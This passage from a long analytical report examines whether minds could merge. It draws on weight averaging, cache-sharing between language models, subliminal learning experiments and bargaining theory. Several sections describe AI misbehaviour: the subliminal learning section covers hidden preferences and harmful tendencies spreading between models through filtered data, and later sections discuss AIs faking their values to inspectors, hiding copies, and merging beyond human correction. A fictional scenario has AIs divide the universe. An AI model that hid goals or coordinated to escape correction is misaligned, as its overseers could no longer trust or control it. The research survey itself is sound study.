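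Networks with a common ancestor avoid the problem, because their units already correspond. If the ancestor has weights *W*, and later training changes two copies by *A* and *B*, the copies have weights *W* + *A* and *W* + *B*, and their average is *W* + (*A* + *B*)/2. The average keeps the ancestor's weights and adds half of each copy's changes. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found in 2022 that averaging several descendants of one image model could produce a network more accurate than the best of them, although those descendants had all trained on the same task.

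Hanson argues that if copies of an uploaded worker adapt to different jobs, it may be hard to combine them into one mind that keeps all their skills. Hanson adds that the copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues tested something close to this in 2022. They trained copies of one image model on eight different tasks, including recognising cars, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. They added the copies' changes to the ancestor, scaled by a common factor: *W* + *k*(*A* + *B* + …). Merging two specialists kept about 99% of their accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept roughly 90%. Lightly specialised copies can therefore be merged with a few lines of code. But Hanson was right that the merged model may perform worse than the specialists, and the loss grew as more of them joined. One cause is that two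 tasks can require the same weight to move in opposite directions.

How long the copies work apart also matters. Sotala and Valpola propose a common memory for several streams of thought, and companies train large AI models in a similar way. Many copies process different data, and the system averages their changes at every step, which keeps the copies from diverging. Averaging less often can also work, but it gets harder the longer the copies train on different data. Hanson's claim is therefore more plausible for workers who have spent years in different jobs than for copies that synchronise every night.

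### Exchanging internal states

Averaging combines what networks have stored, but other researchers have linked networks while the networks are running. As a language model reads, it computes a set of numbers for each piece of text, keeps them in what is called a key-value cache, and uses them when it writes. Models normally communicate by writing text for each other, but one model can also use another's cache directly.

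Copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, but different models usually need a translator. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) found that the caches of two models from the same family lay far apart until a small extra network learned to convert one into the other. They then linked pairs of models and gave them four multiple-choice tests. In one pair, the receiving model averaged 37% alone, 43% with written advice from the other model, and 48% through the direct link. When the translated cache replaced the receiver's own, the score fell to 21%, lower than guessing, so the receiver needed its own reading of the question as well as the other model's.

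In the control test, the receiver linked to a copy of itself averaged 46%. A copy has no new knowledge to contribute, so most of the improvement must have come from the trained link and the extra computation. The other model's different knowledge added only about 1.5 percentage points.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to that of the economist and the physicist. Two models each read a document containing part of the answer to a question, without seeing the question. A third model then received the question and had to combine what the others had read. In one set-up, it gave exactly the right answer 56% of the time through a direct link, compared with 24% when it received the documents as text. Neither sender had to guess what would be useful, whereas the economist and the physicist would have to guess in conversation.

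The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The text version included the complete documents, so the receiver was not missing any facts. A single model given the question and all the documents still scored only 36%. The researchers had trained the direct link on this task, which may explain much of its lead.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the cache the receiver needs. When the receiver could see the school mathematics problems, it solved 88% of them using 10 of the cache's 288 parts, and 92% using all of them. When it had to rely on the cache alone, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts. If minds are similar, a narrow link might be enough for two colleagues looking at the same problem, but not for an economist who lacks the physicist's background.

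A standard interface would reduce the number of translators these links require. Chen and colleagues have to train a separate translator for each direction between each pair of models, which would mean 9,900 translators for a hundred models. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) instead describes a common code, with one adapter into it and one out of it for each model, or 200 in all. Closely related models may not need a translator or an adapter. In *Think Before You Speak* (2026), blending two models' caches improved the receiver's answers, provided the caches had the same dimensions.

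All these methods pass on only what a model is currently working on, which is much less than everything it has learned. A model with expert knowledge of physics will pass on some of that knowledge only if the text it is reading activates it. In the report's terms, these are light links, though some are very good.

### Preferences that travel with unrelated data

The best evidence on whether preferences pass along with knowledge is subliminal learning, an effect Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and used the lists to train a "student", a copy of the original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The experimenters also passed on a tendency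 to give harmful answers.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, then under certain conditions a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student's weights towards the teacher's in general. So when the student learns to copy the teacher's numbers, it also becomes more like the teacher on the subject of owls.

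van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered lists for each preference. They compared each student with a control student whose teacher had no special instruction. With Alibaba's Qwen model, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish that model's lists for one preference, pandas, from the control lists, so filtering out the signal would be difficult. But the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral, and a few animals became less popular after training on their own lists.

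Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a common shortcut in which engineers train a small add-on instead of the whole network. The effect disappeared in their tests when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one setting, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when it saw the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% without that instruction.

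In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model called Pythia. They also varied how closely the teacher and student were related. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded every control student's, and the median increase in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
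| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A common origin is therefore not essential, but it makes a great difference. Networks that can most easily share what they know, through averaging or direct exchange, are also the most likely to pick up each other's preferences, which makes it hard to copy knowledge alone. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a preference in the teacher can appear in the student as a different but related one, so the side effects can be hard to predict. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed preferences down chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before, and found that those that reached the first student faded only slowly. Preferences might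 spread in the same way if people copied memories from a public store, used them and contributed them again.

Still, naming a favourite animal is very different from having a goal that shapes everything a mind does. Some models also pick up almost nothing, so it may be possible to design minds that learn from others without absorbing their goals.

### From networks to brains

Two people resemble the case in the last row of the table. They begin with different wiring and have different experiences, so no neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other, and averaging their connections would make no sense. Translating active signals is more promising, since both the scans and the linked language models suggest that minds with different codes can learn to exchange signals. Two people might also pick up few of each other's preferences by accident, although a rich neural link could carry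 far more than a list of numbers.

Exocortices could change this. If a manufacturer sold identical devices, they would all start with the same weights and then adapt to different owners, which is closer to the second row. Both knowledge and preferences might pass between devices more easily than between brains.

Copies of one upload most resemble the networks that merge well. At the moment of copying, every simulated synapse in one has an exact counterpart in the other, and a programmer could add up their later changes as Ilharco and colleagues did. No one knows whether the result would be a working mind. Brains grow and lose connections as they learn, whereas training in these experiments only adjusted the networks' existing connections. The mathematical explanation of subliminal learning also assumes a particular training method, which brains may not use. But if leakage occurred between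 such copies, it would do less harm than between strangers, because the copies would have started out wanting the same things.

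## Which minds would agree to merge

Minds that could share everything they knew by merging would still have to agree to merge. The argument's third premise is that enough minds have preferences that would allow them to agree. Copies of one upload might agree easily, but strangers would need a reason to merge and some assurance about what the merged mind would do with their resources.

### What merging promises

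Sotala and Valpola present merging partly as a cure for free-riding, a problem that the economist Mancur Olson analysed in 1965. Suppose ten thousand uploads all want a backup power station. Each upload will benefit from the station whether or not it pays, and one payment makes almost no difference to whether anyone builds it. So each has a reason to leave the payment to the others, and they may never get the station, even though all of them would rather pay than go without. If the ten thousand merged, one mind would own all the money and receive all the benefit, so nobody would be left to free-ride.

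Merging could also settle allies' doubts about each other's commitment. They cannot normally see each other's motives, but two minds that could recall each other's thoughts would know whether each had meant what it said. Each would also know what the other was working on, so they would not duplicate work or each leave a job to the other.

Some people might merge for reasons that have little to do with any goal. Sotala and Valpola mention curiosity, as when a person with a weak visual imagination wants to know what a strong one is like. Lovers might merge as a sign of loyalty, and parents might link to their children to pass on experience and values. Motives like these would mostly produce light links or unions of two, so they matter less to an argument about competition.

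The free-riding argument leaves out the uploads' other wants. They hold back from paying for the power station because they want other things too, and they would bring those wants into the merged mind. The merged mind could not free-ride on itself, but it would still have to decide how much to spend on the station and how much on everything else its ten thousand members had wanted. Merging solves the problem of making people pay, but the members have to agree beforehand on how much each member's wishes will count.

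### Reasons to refuse

Some minds want incompatible things, as followers of rival religions do, and others have too little in common to see any point in merging. A less obvious problem is that minds can wrongly think they agree. In an example from Sotala and Valpola, two minds merge to promote communism and then study it more closely. They find that one favours Lenin's version and the other Mao's, or one decides that communism doesn't work at all. They may then want to separate.

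Whether they could disagree like this probably depends on how they merged. In a merged mind with one stream of thought, a leftover conflict might feel like ordinary indecision, since individual people already have many contradictory wishes. If the mind had several streams, each could become the centre of a faction. Sotala and Valpola think that longer and deeper integration may reduce the risk. But they warn that two sets of preferences could interact to produce new ones that neither mind expected, so nobody can know exactly what they are agreeing to.

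Merging would be less frightening if minds could leave afterwards. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), suggests that minds might behave like slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then disperse. However, a partner that can withdraw its resources can also threaten to withdraw them, and much of the appeal of merging is that it would end such threats.

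Many minds would refuse to merge because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it would be the end of them. An upload could get around this by letting a copy merge while the original stays as it is. This works for someone who is content as long as one version of them carries on, but probably not for someone with a strong instinct for self-preservation, because the copy would have the same instinct and refuse too.

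Privacy is harder to get around, since some of the secrets a person remembers belong to other people. If two of the hundred merging lawyers had represented opposite sides in a dispute, merging would reveal each client's confidences to the other side's lawyer. A lawyer with nothing personal to hide might still refuse for that reason.

The last obstacle is sabotage. In a world of uploads, someone could create a flawed mind and have it join an enemy's group. Sotala and Valpola suggest that the flaw might be a hidden difference in goals, false information, or a defect that disrupts the joining itself. A spy could learn more in a merged mind than in a firm, because it could recall everything the others know. Even an honest partner can be dangerous if enemies might capture it and extract all its knowledge.

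These obstacles do not affect all minds equally. An upload with few secrets, simple goals and little attachment to its identity would have hardly any reason to refuse a merger, apart from fear of sabotage. A few such minds may be enough for the third premise to hold.

### Merging as a trade

Minds with different goals might still merge if each could trust the merged mind to serve its own goals as well as the other's. Sotala and Valpola compare this to an alliance in which neither party can betray the other, because after merging there are no longer two parties. Merging is easiest when the goals don't conflict. A mind that wanted to protect Finland's economic interests could merge with one that wanted to protect Sweden's without giving up much, but it would have to think harder about merging with one that wanted to protect Uganda's.

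The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) had already made a similar argument about AIs in *trade or merge?*, starting from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the expense of getting managers and staff to act in the owners' interest.

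Dai thought AIs could merge without lasting agency costs. They would jointly build a third AI with a goal that combined theirs, and hand over all their information and property to it. Each would have to check the new AI only once, during construction, which seemed to Dai much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. The new AI replaces its makers rather than linking their minds, but the makers face the same decision as minds considering a link.

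On this basis, Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that could not merge but could rewrite themselves might all adopt a common goal instead, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Dai noticed that this version could stall once only two groups remained, since no third party would be left.

In his essay *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson hopes that advanced machines will keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property, so that people can live comfortably on their savings. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) argues against relying on this, because AIs that can combine their goals would not need laws among themselves.

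The same post suggests that an AI built to accept human correction, meaning that people can shut it down or change how it works, may be unable to merge with one that does not. If people could still change the merged AI, they could remove the other partner's goals from it, and if they could not, the first AI would have given up the correctability its developers wanted. If merging brings a large advantage, correctable AIs would be at a disadvantage, but they could still trade, so they would lose only whatever merging offers beyond a good contract.

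### The terms of the bargain

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a mind likes better. If two minds have utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, the usual proposal is that the merged mind should maximise

*w* · *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *U*₂

where *w* is the bargaining weight of the first mind, between 0 and 1. The proposal rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the two minds have the same beliefs, and they want a deal that nobody could improve for one of them without making it worse for the other. Every such deal maximises this sum for some value of *w*. The theorem does not tell them which value to choose.

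Suppose the economist and the physicist are now uploads with 100 units of resources each, and each spends 20 on guarding against the other. That leaves each of them 80 to use. If they merge, they need no guards and have 200 between them. Suppose also that each one's utility is the logarithm of the resources spent on that person's goals, so that every doubling is worth the same. If *x* units go to the economist's goals, the merged mind maximises

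*w* · ln(*x*) + (1 − *w*) · ln(200 − *x*)

At the best division, moving a little more to either side gains nothing, so *w*/*x* = (1 − *w*)/(200 − *x*). This gives *x* = 200*w*, meaning the economist's goals get a share *w* of the total. The economist gets more than 80 units if *w* is above 0.4, and the physicist does if *w* is below 0.6, so both gain from any weight in between. At 0.5, each gets 100 units.

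The range shrinks if merging uses up resources. If it uses up 20 units, only weights between about 0.44 and 0.56 benefit both minds, and if it uses up 40, there is nothing to gain. The range also shrinks if the two minds trust each other, because they use less on guards to begin with. So in this example, the minds that trust each other least have the most to gain from merging, but they will also find it hardest to agree.

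The result looks very different if utility is linear, so that each mind values its thousandth unit as much as its first.

| Economist's weight | Units for the economist's goals, logarithmic utility | Units for the economist's goals, linear utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 100 | any amount from 0 to 200 |
| 0.55 | 110 | 200 |
| 0.60 | 120 | 200 |

With linear utility, a unit spent on the economist's goals adds *w* to the sum and a unit spent on the physicist's adds 1 − *w*. The merged mind therefore spends everything on whichever goals have the larger weight. If *w* is 0.5, it has no reason to prefer one division over another.

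This affects a well-known example by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted on the *value handshakes* page of the forum LessWrong. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets an alien AI that wants to fill it with thumbtacks, and both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Rather than fight, they merge into an AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". Alexander points out that this is better than dividing up territory, because the merged AI can use each material for whatever it suits best and any third party would face a single opponent. But if both AIs have linear utilities and the two products take the same resources to make, a merged AI that gives their utilities weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would make only paperclips.

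A lottery would fix this. The AIs could agree on a 60% chance that the merged AI makes only paperclips and a 40% chance that it makes only thumbtacks. Each would then expect as much as from the war, without the losses of fighting one. In the economist's case, with linear utilities, any chance of winning between 40% and 60% would leave both sides better off on average. Because the loser would get nothing, they would have to make the result binding before they drew lots. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the mathematician Andrew Critch suggests instead adjusting both utility functions very slightly so that extra units are worth a little less. The merged mind could then aim for a particular division.

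Within the range that benefits both, the weight depends on bargaining power. Alexander's AIs set it by their chances of winning a war, but willingness to do damage can matter more than strength. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs divide up the universe beyond Earth. Two of them would probably lose a war against the third, but they get 75% between them because the third represents people who would suffer in the fighting, and it prefers a small certain share to a risk of losing everything.

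Minds would also have reasons to lie about their position. Critch warns that a party may exaggerate how well it could do without a deal to get a better offer. If the economist convinced the physicist that it would get 95 units by fighting, when it would really get 80, its lowest acceptable weight would appear to rise from 0.4 to 0.475. If both insisted that they could get 105 by fighting, no weight would satisfy both, and they would miss a deal that would have helped them both.

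A party might also exaggerate how much the outcome matters to it. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying someone's whole utility function by ten leaves their preferences the same, but it changes the sum. If the economist did this and the physicist accepted equal weights, about 182 of the 200 units would go to the economist's goals. The two would have to agree on a common scale before they could set meaningful weights.

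### When the minds disagree about the facts

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that fixed weights work only if the two minds have the same beliefs. In their example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

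If the robot splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weight would lead the robot to do this. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is above two thirds, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below one third, Bob always does. Dai had proposed averaging the two minds' beliefs and, separately, their utilities, which would also split the cake if the weights were equal.

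The rule that Critch and Russell derive has two parts. When the merged mind judges how well an action serves one party's goals, it must use that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability which that party gave to whatever then happened. If the economist starts with weight *w* and gave the event a probability of *p*₁, and the physicist gave it *p*₂, the economist's new weight is

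*w* · *p*₁ / (*w* · *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *p*₂)

Suppose the economist and the physicist start with equal weights, and the economist gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the physicist gives it 0.2. If the event happens, the economist's weight becomes 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the physicist's falls to 0.2. If they give a second event the same probabilities and it also happens, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06.

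The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The reason lies in the proof, which uses a single decision-maker who could be in either of two worlds. In one, the economist's beliefs are correct and only the economist's goals matter, and in the other, the same is true of the physicist. The decision-maker thinks the chance of being in the economist's world is *w*. The plan this decision-maker would choose is also a deal that nobody can improve for one party without hurting the other. As evidence comes in, the decision-maker shifts towards the world that predicted it better, and so towards that person's goals. That person's goals gain weight because the two have in effect made a bet on the facts, not because those goals are more worthy.

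With logarithmic utilities and 200 units, the bet on the first event leaves 160 units for the goals of whoever was right and 40 for the other's. Both find this attractive beforehand, because each is 80% sure of winning and values the arrangement as highly as a guaranteed 121 units, compared with 100 under fixed equal weights. Afterwards, the loser has half of the 80 units it would have had without merging. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts are useful only if the parties remain willing to honour them once they know who has won. A merged mind that could still split would be most likely to do so at that point.

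The result may matter less for minds that share memories than for nations or companies that jointly own a machine, which Critch and Russell had in mind. Their theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Once the economist and the physicist could each recall everything the other had seen, many of their disagreements would probably disappear, and fixed weights would be enough.

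They would still have to agree on the weights before sharing their memories. Critch points out that one party might accept a lower weight in return for learning what the other has observed. If the physicist shared everything before bargaining, there would be nothing left to trade. Both therefore have a reason to withhold what they know until they have agreed on terms, but without that knowledge neither can tell how valuable the other would be as a partner.

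### Whether anyone could trust the deal

All of this assumes that minds have utility functions, and humans may not. People's choices change with their mood and with the wording of the question, and no one has found a list of a person's wants in the brain. But minds might not need to write their values down to merge. If researchers could isolate the part of each mind's network that evaluates outcomes, the merged mind could run both parts and average their evaluations. Hanson's doubt about whether values can be separated from the rest of a large mind applies here too. Couples and business partners combine their preferences without a formula, but they have to keep renegotiating, which is one of the burdens that merging was supposed to remove.

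A mind could also fake its values, as a saboteur would. Millidge expects AIs to be much better than people at detecting this, because they could read each other's source code and internal activity, while people have to judge by faces and behaviour. But a program's owner can show a partner one version and run another, and a mind that knew an inspection was coming might prepare for it.

The usual reply builds on Dai's idea of a jointly built successor. The two minds agree on a design, build the successor where both can inspect every step, and only then hand over their resources and shut down. To protect whoever hands over first, they can program the successor to serve only that mind's goals if the other fails to follow. They can also transfer everything in small instalments, so neither ever has much at risk.

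This makes lying about goals much less useful. A mind that falsely claimed to love thumbtacks to get a deal would give its resources to a successor that makes thumbtacks. It could still gain by bluffing about its strength, as in the negotiation over weights, or by secretly keeping some of its resources and a copy of itself. Software is easy to hide, so proving that no copy exists could be harder than checking the successor.

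The inspectors also have to understand what they are inspecting. In the AI Futures Project scenario, three AIs enforce their deal by designing a successor, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips. The plan requires new chips that can run nothing else, and these take nearly a year to make. For the first few months, governments must shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. Even then, the three are only "fairly certain" that the successor has the goals they agreed on, though in the story it does. The scenario is fiction and can't show how such a deal would really go, but the AI Futures Project evidently doesn't expect verification to be easy, even for minds far more capable than people.

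Uploads would find it harder than designed AIs to agree to merge. People can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, so two uploads could watch every step of the copying and still not know what the combined brain would want. Dai's argument that a new mind is easier to check than an old one applies to minds designed from scratch, so it gives little help to two uploads who want to join their existing brains.

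Checking the successor once may not be enough either. Millidge warns of "mind cancer", in which some part of a merged mind starts to reproduce for its own benefit. A large merged mind would then need permanent defences against its own parts. These defences closely resemble the agency costs Dai expected merging to avoid, and they would probably grow with the number of parts that can act separately.

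Merging may still be possible, but minds that can't trust each other are unlikely to become able to merge safely in a single step. Engineers can already average the weights of two AI models, but that is very different from two agents examining each other, agreeing on terms and being sure that both will keep to them. If that ability improves gradually, early deals will be partial and easy to reverse, and some will fail because of cheating. Other people and institutions would have time to notice merged minds becoming more common and respond. The first minds to merge completely would probably be those that already had good reason to trust each other, and they would benefit least from no longer having to guard against each other.

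## Whether merged minds would do better work

Minds that already trust each other would need some other reason to merge. The argument's fourth premise is that merged minds do better work than separate ones, even after accounting for the drawbacks of merging. Their closest rivals would be similar minds that stay separate and talk. Talking takes little effort and people are good at it, so a link would have to improve on it by enough to outweigh those drawbacks.

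### What talking already achieves

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested how well two people can combine what they see. Each pair watched two displays, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. One display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the other patches, and each person chose which display had it. If they disagreed, they discussed it until they settled on an answer. The researchers measured each person's and each pair's sensitivity by how sharply their answers improved as the difference in contrast grew.

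Suppose each person's impression is the true difference plus some random noise, and sensitivity *s* is one divided by the size of that noise. A person's confidence depends on the impression divided by the noise. If two people share only their confidence, the best they can do is add the two figures together. The true difference then counts *s*₁ + *s*₂ times, while two independent noises of size 1 add up to a noise of √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

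(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

If they could also share the impression itself and how noisy it was, they could give the more reliable one extra weight. Their sensitivity would then be

√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

| Partners' sensitivities | Following the better partner | Sharing confidence | Sharing the raw signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 0.6 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 1 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
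| 1 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

If one partner is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, sharing confidence makes the pair less accurate than the stronger partner alone, because the weaker partner's confident mistakes count as much as the stronger partner's confident correct answers. Sharing the raw signal never makes the pair less accurate than the stronger partner, at least in theory.

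Real pairs behaved as if they shared only confidence. Fifteen pairs with similar eyesight did better together than their better member did alone. In a second experiment with 11 pairs, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added noise to one partner's display on some trials. On those trials the pairs had no reliable advantage, and most of those below the 40% mark did worse than their better member. The researchers could not rule out that people had shared more than confidence and used it badly. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, a follow-up, gave the noise to the same partner throughout. Pairs who talked did significantly worse than the better partner, so they did not learn to defer even when the difference between them was constant.

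A close link could therefore improve on talk by carrying the signal that people can't put into words, but in this model the improvement is small. A sensible pair would share confidence when they are well matched and otherwise follow the better partner. Compared with that policy, sharing the raw signal gains at most about 8%, when one partner is 41% as sensitive as the other, and nothing when they are equally sensitive.

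Sharing confidence also takes little bandwidth. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* applies the same formula to pairs who communicated by touch. Interpreting confidence is harder because, as *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes, the same statement of confidence can mean very different things coming from different people. Partners have to learn each other's habits, and joined brains would also have to learn each other's signals.

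The economist and the physicist might gain much more than 8%. Bahrami's pairs always knew what question they were answering and that their partner had seen the same thing. Merging is supposed to help when neither person knows that the other has something relevant, and the formulas don't cover that case.

### Minds that make the same mistakes

Groups can judge better than individuals because their members' errors partly cancel. Suppose *N* equally accurate minds estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance (average squared error) of 1, and any two minds' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average is

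*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*

Adding minds shrinks only the second term. If *ρ* is 0.5, the variance is 0.75 with two minds and 0.55 with ten, and it never falls below 0.5 however many are added. Two minds with unrelated errors would have a variance of 0.5.

Merging may raise the correlation between members' errors. Minds that recall the same things and focus on the same interpretation are likely to misread new evidence in the same way. If merging raised *ρ* from 0.2 to 0.5, a very large group would be worth two independent minds instead of five. Stapledon's Martians had this problem, as they were too alike to add much to one another.

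Separate minds can count the same evidence more than once, a problem that merging could solve. If three colleagues read the same mistaken report, each may take the other two's agreement as extra evidence. *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* models individuals who weigh their neighbours' opinions correctly except that they ignore such overlaps. Ignoring them can start a cascade, in which a few early opinions sweep through the group. A merged mind could recall that all three beliefs came from one report and count it once. Merging might therefore help a group use the evidence it already has, while making it worse at interpreting new evidence.

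An experiment with AI agents suggests that giving similar minds different inputs could restore some variety. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two options. Groups running on a model called Sol averaged 6.00 completions when the agents saw no extra number, 5.12 when all nine saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Gemini groups improved similarly, but Haiku agents chose the same option whatever they saw. The researchers used the same numbers in the last two conditions and changed only who received them, so the benefit came from giving the agents different inputs. A merged mind with several streams of thought might need something similar to stop them all trying the same thing.

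### The cost of keeping up

Minds that work together also have to spend time finding out what the others are doing. If each of *N* minds spends 1% of its time on each of the others, the group's output, measured in full-time minds, is

*N*(1 − 0.01(*N* − 1))

| Minds in the group | Output in full-time minds |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 25 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 25.5 |
| 75 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 |

Output peaks near 50 minds, when each spends about half its time keeping up with the others. A better link would raise the peak. If following one other mind took only 0.1% of a mind's time, the best size would be about 500 minds, with an output of about 250. This is an advantage over talk, but there is still a best size as long as every mind has to follow every other.

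Sandberg points out that few minds need constant contact with all the others, and describes layouts that need fewer links. In a hierarchy, coordinators pass information between groups, though those at the top can become a bottleneck. On a bus, everyone uses one fast shared channel. In a hypercube, each mind links directly to only log₂ *N* others, so 1,024 minds would need 10 links each instead of 1,023. If each link reduced a mind's output by 1%, and passing on other minds' messages took no time, the hypercube would do the work of about 920 separate minds.

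But a message might need ten steps to cross that hypercube. If the physicist's knowledge has to pass through nine other minds to reach the economist, and each has to decide whether to pass it on, getting it is more like asking around an office than remembering. Sandberg suggests changing the layout to suit the task, with small temporary groups for work that divides easily and closer links for work that doesn't. Separate people already do this by meeting and parting. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2024), in *Theory of Mind Enhances Collective Intelligence*, call such groups "liquid brains" and those with lasting connections "solid" ones. They consider it an open question which kind is better at which problems.

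The common memory that Sotala and Valpola propose would avoid most of this traffic, since each stream of thought could look up only what it needed. But each stream would have to find the right memory among those of every member. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a single AI agent that held a whole team's skills performed about as well as the team, with less delay and much less text to process. Beyond a certain number of skills, it got worse at choosing between them, mainly because some were easy to confuse, though sorting them into a hierarchy helped. A mind made from a hundred lawyers could have similar trouble, since many of its memories would be alike.

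### Groupthink and infectious ideas

Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to stop questioning its assumptions and lose touch with reality. Sandberg warns that a group mind that has to keep its members in line may suppress the dissent that would correct it. He also suggests that closely linking minds could reduce the problem, because a dissenter could share all the thinking behind a view, rather than just stating it and giving some reasons, as in a meeting. The others could then test the view as a model of the world instead of treating it as a challenge to the group.

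This reply works best when the members still think separately. In a single stream of thought, biased competition might suppress a minority view before it became conscious. Several streams could keep the argument going longer. The members would also need different assumptions, because a group that shares a mistaken one can examine every step of someone's reasoning and still approve it.

Close links would spread harmful ideas as quickly as useful ones. In the hypercube of 1,024 minds, either kind could reach everyone in ten steps. Sandberg compares harmful ideas to computer viruses and expects some to arise by accident from a group mind's ordinary thinking, so keeping strangers out would not be enough. He doubts a group mind could eliminate them all, and suggests cultivating harmless ideas that compete with them, as a kind of immune system. When two group minds connect, they might also use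 some members as a firewall. Each defence slows communication or keeps some members separate, which gives up some of the intended benefit of merging.

Some members might also do less than their share. In human groups, people tend to put in less effort when nobody can trace the result back to them, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. Sandberg expects a group mind to be good at catching such members, because its network could record what everyone was doing.

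### Evidence from teams of AI agents

Researchers have recently found diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents, and several other problems that merging might solve. Most of these agents communicate in text and keep separate memories, so their teams are organisations rather than merged minds. But comparing a team with a single agent that has everything in one memory gives some indication of what merging could change.

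Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 tests comparing single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with matched computing budgets. On average the teams did 0.3% worse, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, teams with a lead agent scored 63% and single agents scored 35%, because the team's agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. In planning tasks set in the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks.

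Memory is part of the explanation, because a single agent can draw on everything it has done so far, whereas team members have to compress what they know into messages. A merged mind with several streams of thought and a shared memory might therefore combine the team's gains in finance with the single agent's success in planning, though Kim and colleagues did not test anything like that. In one planning task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. More streams of thought would not have helped, because there was so little of the task to divide.

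Larger teams run into the limits that the formula for keeping up predicts. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), as teams of copies of one model grew, their accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, sharply on reasoning tasks and more gently on tests of knowledge. Teams of the smallest models got worse as they grew. Because each team's members were all copies, the tests could not measure the benefit of combining different expertise. Large teams can still do remarkable work. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from a large number of agents working together.

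*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when no one is responsible for the whole job. Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers was asked to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how to balance the two targets.

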